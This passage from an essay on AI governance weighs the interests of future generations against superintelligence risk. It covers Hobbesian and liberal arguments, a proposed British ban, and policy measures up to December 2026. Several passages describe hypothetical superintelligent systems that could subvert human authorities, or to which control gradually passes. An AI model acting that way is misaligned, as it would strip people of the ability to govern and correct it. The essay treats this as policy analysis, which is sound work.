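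Much of this fits Sears's theory. Neither country knows how large an advantage the other could gain from AI, so the balance of power looks unstable. Many American leaders also already saw China as the main threat. But the people who warn about the danger have much better access to power than Bohr had in 1944. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before he appeared in front of the MPs. These executives are awkward messengers, however, because they are also building the technology.

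A government might decline to slow AI down even if it had no fear of China. Unlike the atomic bomb, which hardly anyone had a daily use for, AI is used by millions of people at work, and investors have put enormous sums into it.

A Hobbesian state does have another selfish reason to act. Its sovereign cannot tolerate a second power in its territory that ignores its commands, and a superintelligence might be one. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban superintelligence in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of superintelligence, which covers systems able to damage British security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have proposed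 a similar ban in the United States.

The British bill would protect future generations from AI systems that overthrow the government. It would do less to protect them from a government that used obedient AI systems to stay in power indefinitely, because the human authorities would still be functioning. The bill also had no government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

### When the state no longer needs its people

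Hobbes begins *Leviathan* by comparing the state to an automaton, a machine that moves by springs and wheels like a watch. David Runciman builds on this comparison in *The Handover* (2023), arguing that states and corporations are artificial agents. People built them and work inside them, but they can reach decisions that no individual would have made, they outlast their members, and they have no conscience of their own.

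In Runciman's view, people handed power to artificial agents, including states, centuries before computers existed. This made many people richer and safer, but it also gave states the means to fight world wars and build nuclear arsenals. He thinks we should now worry about how these older agents will combine with AI, and whether human beings will still have a place between them.

That question matters for the Hobbesian case, which relied on the idea that weak subjects make a weak sovereign. Suppose a state gets 90 percent of its revenue from taxing wages and workers' spending. It will need healthy, educated workers in thirty years, so it has a reason to look after today's children and those not yet born. If AI companies come to supply 90 percent of its revenue and drones guard its borders, it could lose very little by letting its schools decay.

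Oil-rich countries offer a rough comparison, since their governments also depend less on taxing workers. Equatorial Guinea became rich from oil in the 1990s, but its ruling family kept much of the money and most of its people stayed poor. Norway, which had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, saved a large part of its oil revenue in a fund meant to benefit later generations too. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that people should secure control over their government before it stops depending on them.

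States also differ from AI in a way that strengthens Runciman's worry. A state can act only through people, and on his reading of Hobbes it lasts only while they keep behaving as if it were real. It can fail if soldiers go home and tax collectors stop collecting. If AI systems did those jobs, a state might carry on after nearly everyone had stopped believing in it. Hobbes's "Artificiall Eternity of life" would then no longer depend on each new generation's obedience, and the state would lose its main reason to protect people not yet born.

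### Keeping the power to revise

Theorists who put justice first can ask that later people not only survive but also remain able to change the institutions they inherit. Thompson's trustees would be responsible for preserving this ability. Goldstein and Salib argue in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) that democratically governed markets are the best way to preserve it, even in a future with superintelligence and space settlements.

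Goldstein and Salib think writers on the long-run future have paid too little attention to how institutions adapt. Marx saw real problems in early industrial capitalism, such as low wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted they would end in crisis. Instead, industrial democracies built welfare states and wages rose. Goldstein and Salib say nobody could have planned the details, because nobody knew a coal miner's descendants might work as ultrasound technicians. They list several advantages of democracy, including that it corrects errors, lets people with different values compromise, and allows the rich to credibly promise to share their wealth.

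Goldstein and Salib apply this reasoning to the fear that whoever first reaches the resources of space will keep them forever. Rockefeller's Standard Oil once had a similar lead, but it doesn't dominate the world today, because owners trade, inventors find substitutes, and governments can break up monopolies. Goldstein and Salib therefore resist plans for common ownership of space. They are also suspicious of the "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would settle its values before doing anything irreversible. They think it could become illiberal in practice, even though it sounds liberal.

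The history is encouraging, but it may have depended on conditions that AI will change. Nineteenth-century workers could strike, and the rich had reason to fear a revolution. An owner whose machines do the work and guard the factory has less to fear from either. The American government could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it was stronger than the company. Goldstein and Salib accept that liberal institutions may need radical updating, and they give the example of AI voters, which would be easy to copy. If a country of 40 million voters gave AI systems the vote, someone could create 50 million copies overnight and win every election.

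Error correction is also less useful when an error is permanent. A parliament can repeal a bad tax, but nobody could reverse extinction or remove a locked-in regime. So the liberal case needs a rule for the few irreversible decisions. Rawls's later test offers one if the parties imagine that a failed gamble might leave survivors under a machine-enforced tyranny. Those survivors would want their ancestors to have waited until the risk was much lower than 19 percent. As before, the test works less well for a painless extinction.

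A ban on superintelligence might create lock-in of its own. Bostrom warns that a tightly enforced worldwide ban could become permanent by accident, and that the system needed to enforce it could become totalitarian. He finds a pause less worrying if the leading developer chooses it, because it ends when a competitor catches up. But it would then end whether or not the work is finished. A ban with a fixed term would give later generations more choice, provided the inspectors' powers ended with it.

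Druzin, Boute and Ramsden conclude that existing international law obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They argue that the right to life requires states to protect people from lethal dangers, and that the precautionary principle forbids states from waiting for scientific certainty when the harm could be irreversible. They acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about exactly what the precautionary principle requires, so a government that didn't want this duty could dispute it.

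The argument also covers only part of what later people could lose. The right to life belongs most clearly to people who are alive, and control could pass gradually to machines without anyone dying. Bostrom's dying patients could appeal to the same right to demand a faster launch. Courts would then have to weigh deaths from ordinary disease against a risk that nobody can measure.

### What governments had done by December 2026

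On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models, appoint an internal team to check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee all of this. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't set up a common auditor or testing method.

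The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) has the longest extracts from the accord, in which the signatories speak of "the American people and the world" and of "a safe future for everyone". Those phrases could include people not yet born, though none of the four promises depends on including them. The signatories also say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. A federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

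A few days before the accord, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue, as Axios and Reuters reported that month. The two governments used different names for the talks in their separate statements. A dialogue doesn't oblige either country to build AI more slowly, but modest arrangements can come before larger ones. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 and within two months agreed to ban most nuclear tests.

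The European Union's AI Act binds companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to public health and to society as a whole.

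Druzin and colleagues object that the Act does not directly confront extinction. That is true of its main text, but its preamble mentions problems of human control, and a voluntary code that the Commission approved in 2025 calls for developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model. Expert guidelines from 2019 called for AI to benefit "all human beings, including future generations". The Act's preamble draws on those guidelines and calls for AI that benefits all human beings and for attention to long-term effects, but it omits the reference to future generations.

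Britain has made proposals rather than laws. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out Andy Burnham's four guardrails for AI: people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and the public should benefit. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" based on these ideas at a summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

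Britain funds the AI Security Institute to look for dangers from AI, with about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, which receives roughly $10 million a year. But the institute has no law to enforce. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) points out that Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto. The article's full headline adds voters of generations "to come", but its argument is mainly about risks to British citizens.

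| Measure | Whom it is meant to protect | Does it bind? | Does it mention future generations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Customers, the public, "the American people and the world" | No | Not by name, but promises "a safe future for everyone" |
| US–China dialogue | Both countries, from AI incidents | No limits on AI reported | Not in the reported terms |
| EU AI Act | People in the EU: their health, safety and fundamental rights | Yes, with fines | Not by name, but the preamble mentions long-term effects |
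| British guardrails | The public | Not yet agreed | No |

People born in 2150 may benefit from these measures even though none of the measures mentions them. The omission matters more where their interests differ from ours. None of the four measures limits how much extinction risk living people may accept to live longer. The measures also might not stop a government from gradually handing its decisions to AI systems, since each system might pass its own safety test.

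Burnham's main principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". A tyrant with perfectly obedient machines would satisfy it. Burnham also said that elected governments that serve the public must shape AI's future. That requirement would rule out the tyrant, as long as people in 2150 can still hold elections and remove those they elect.
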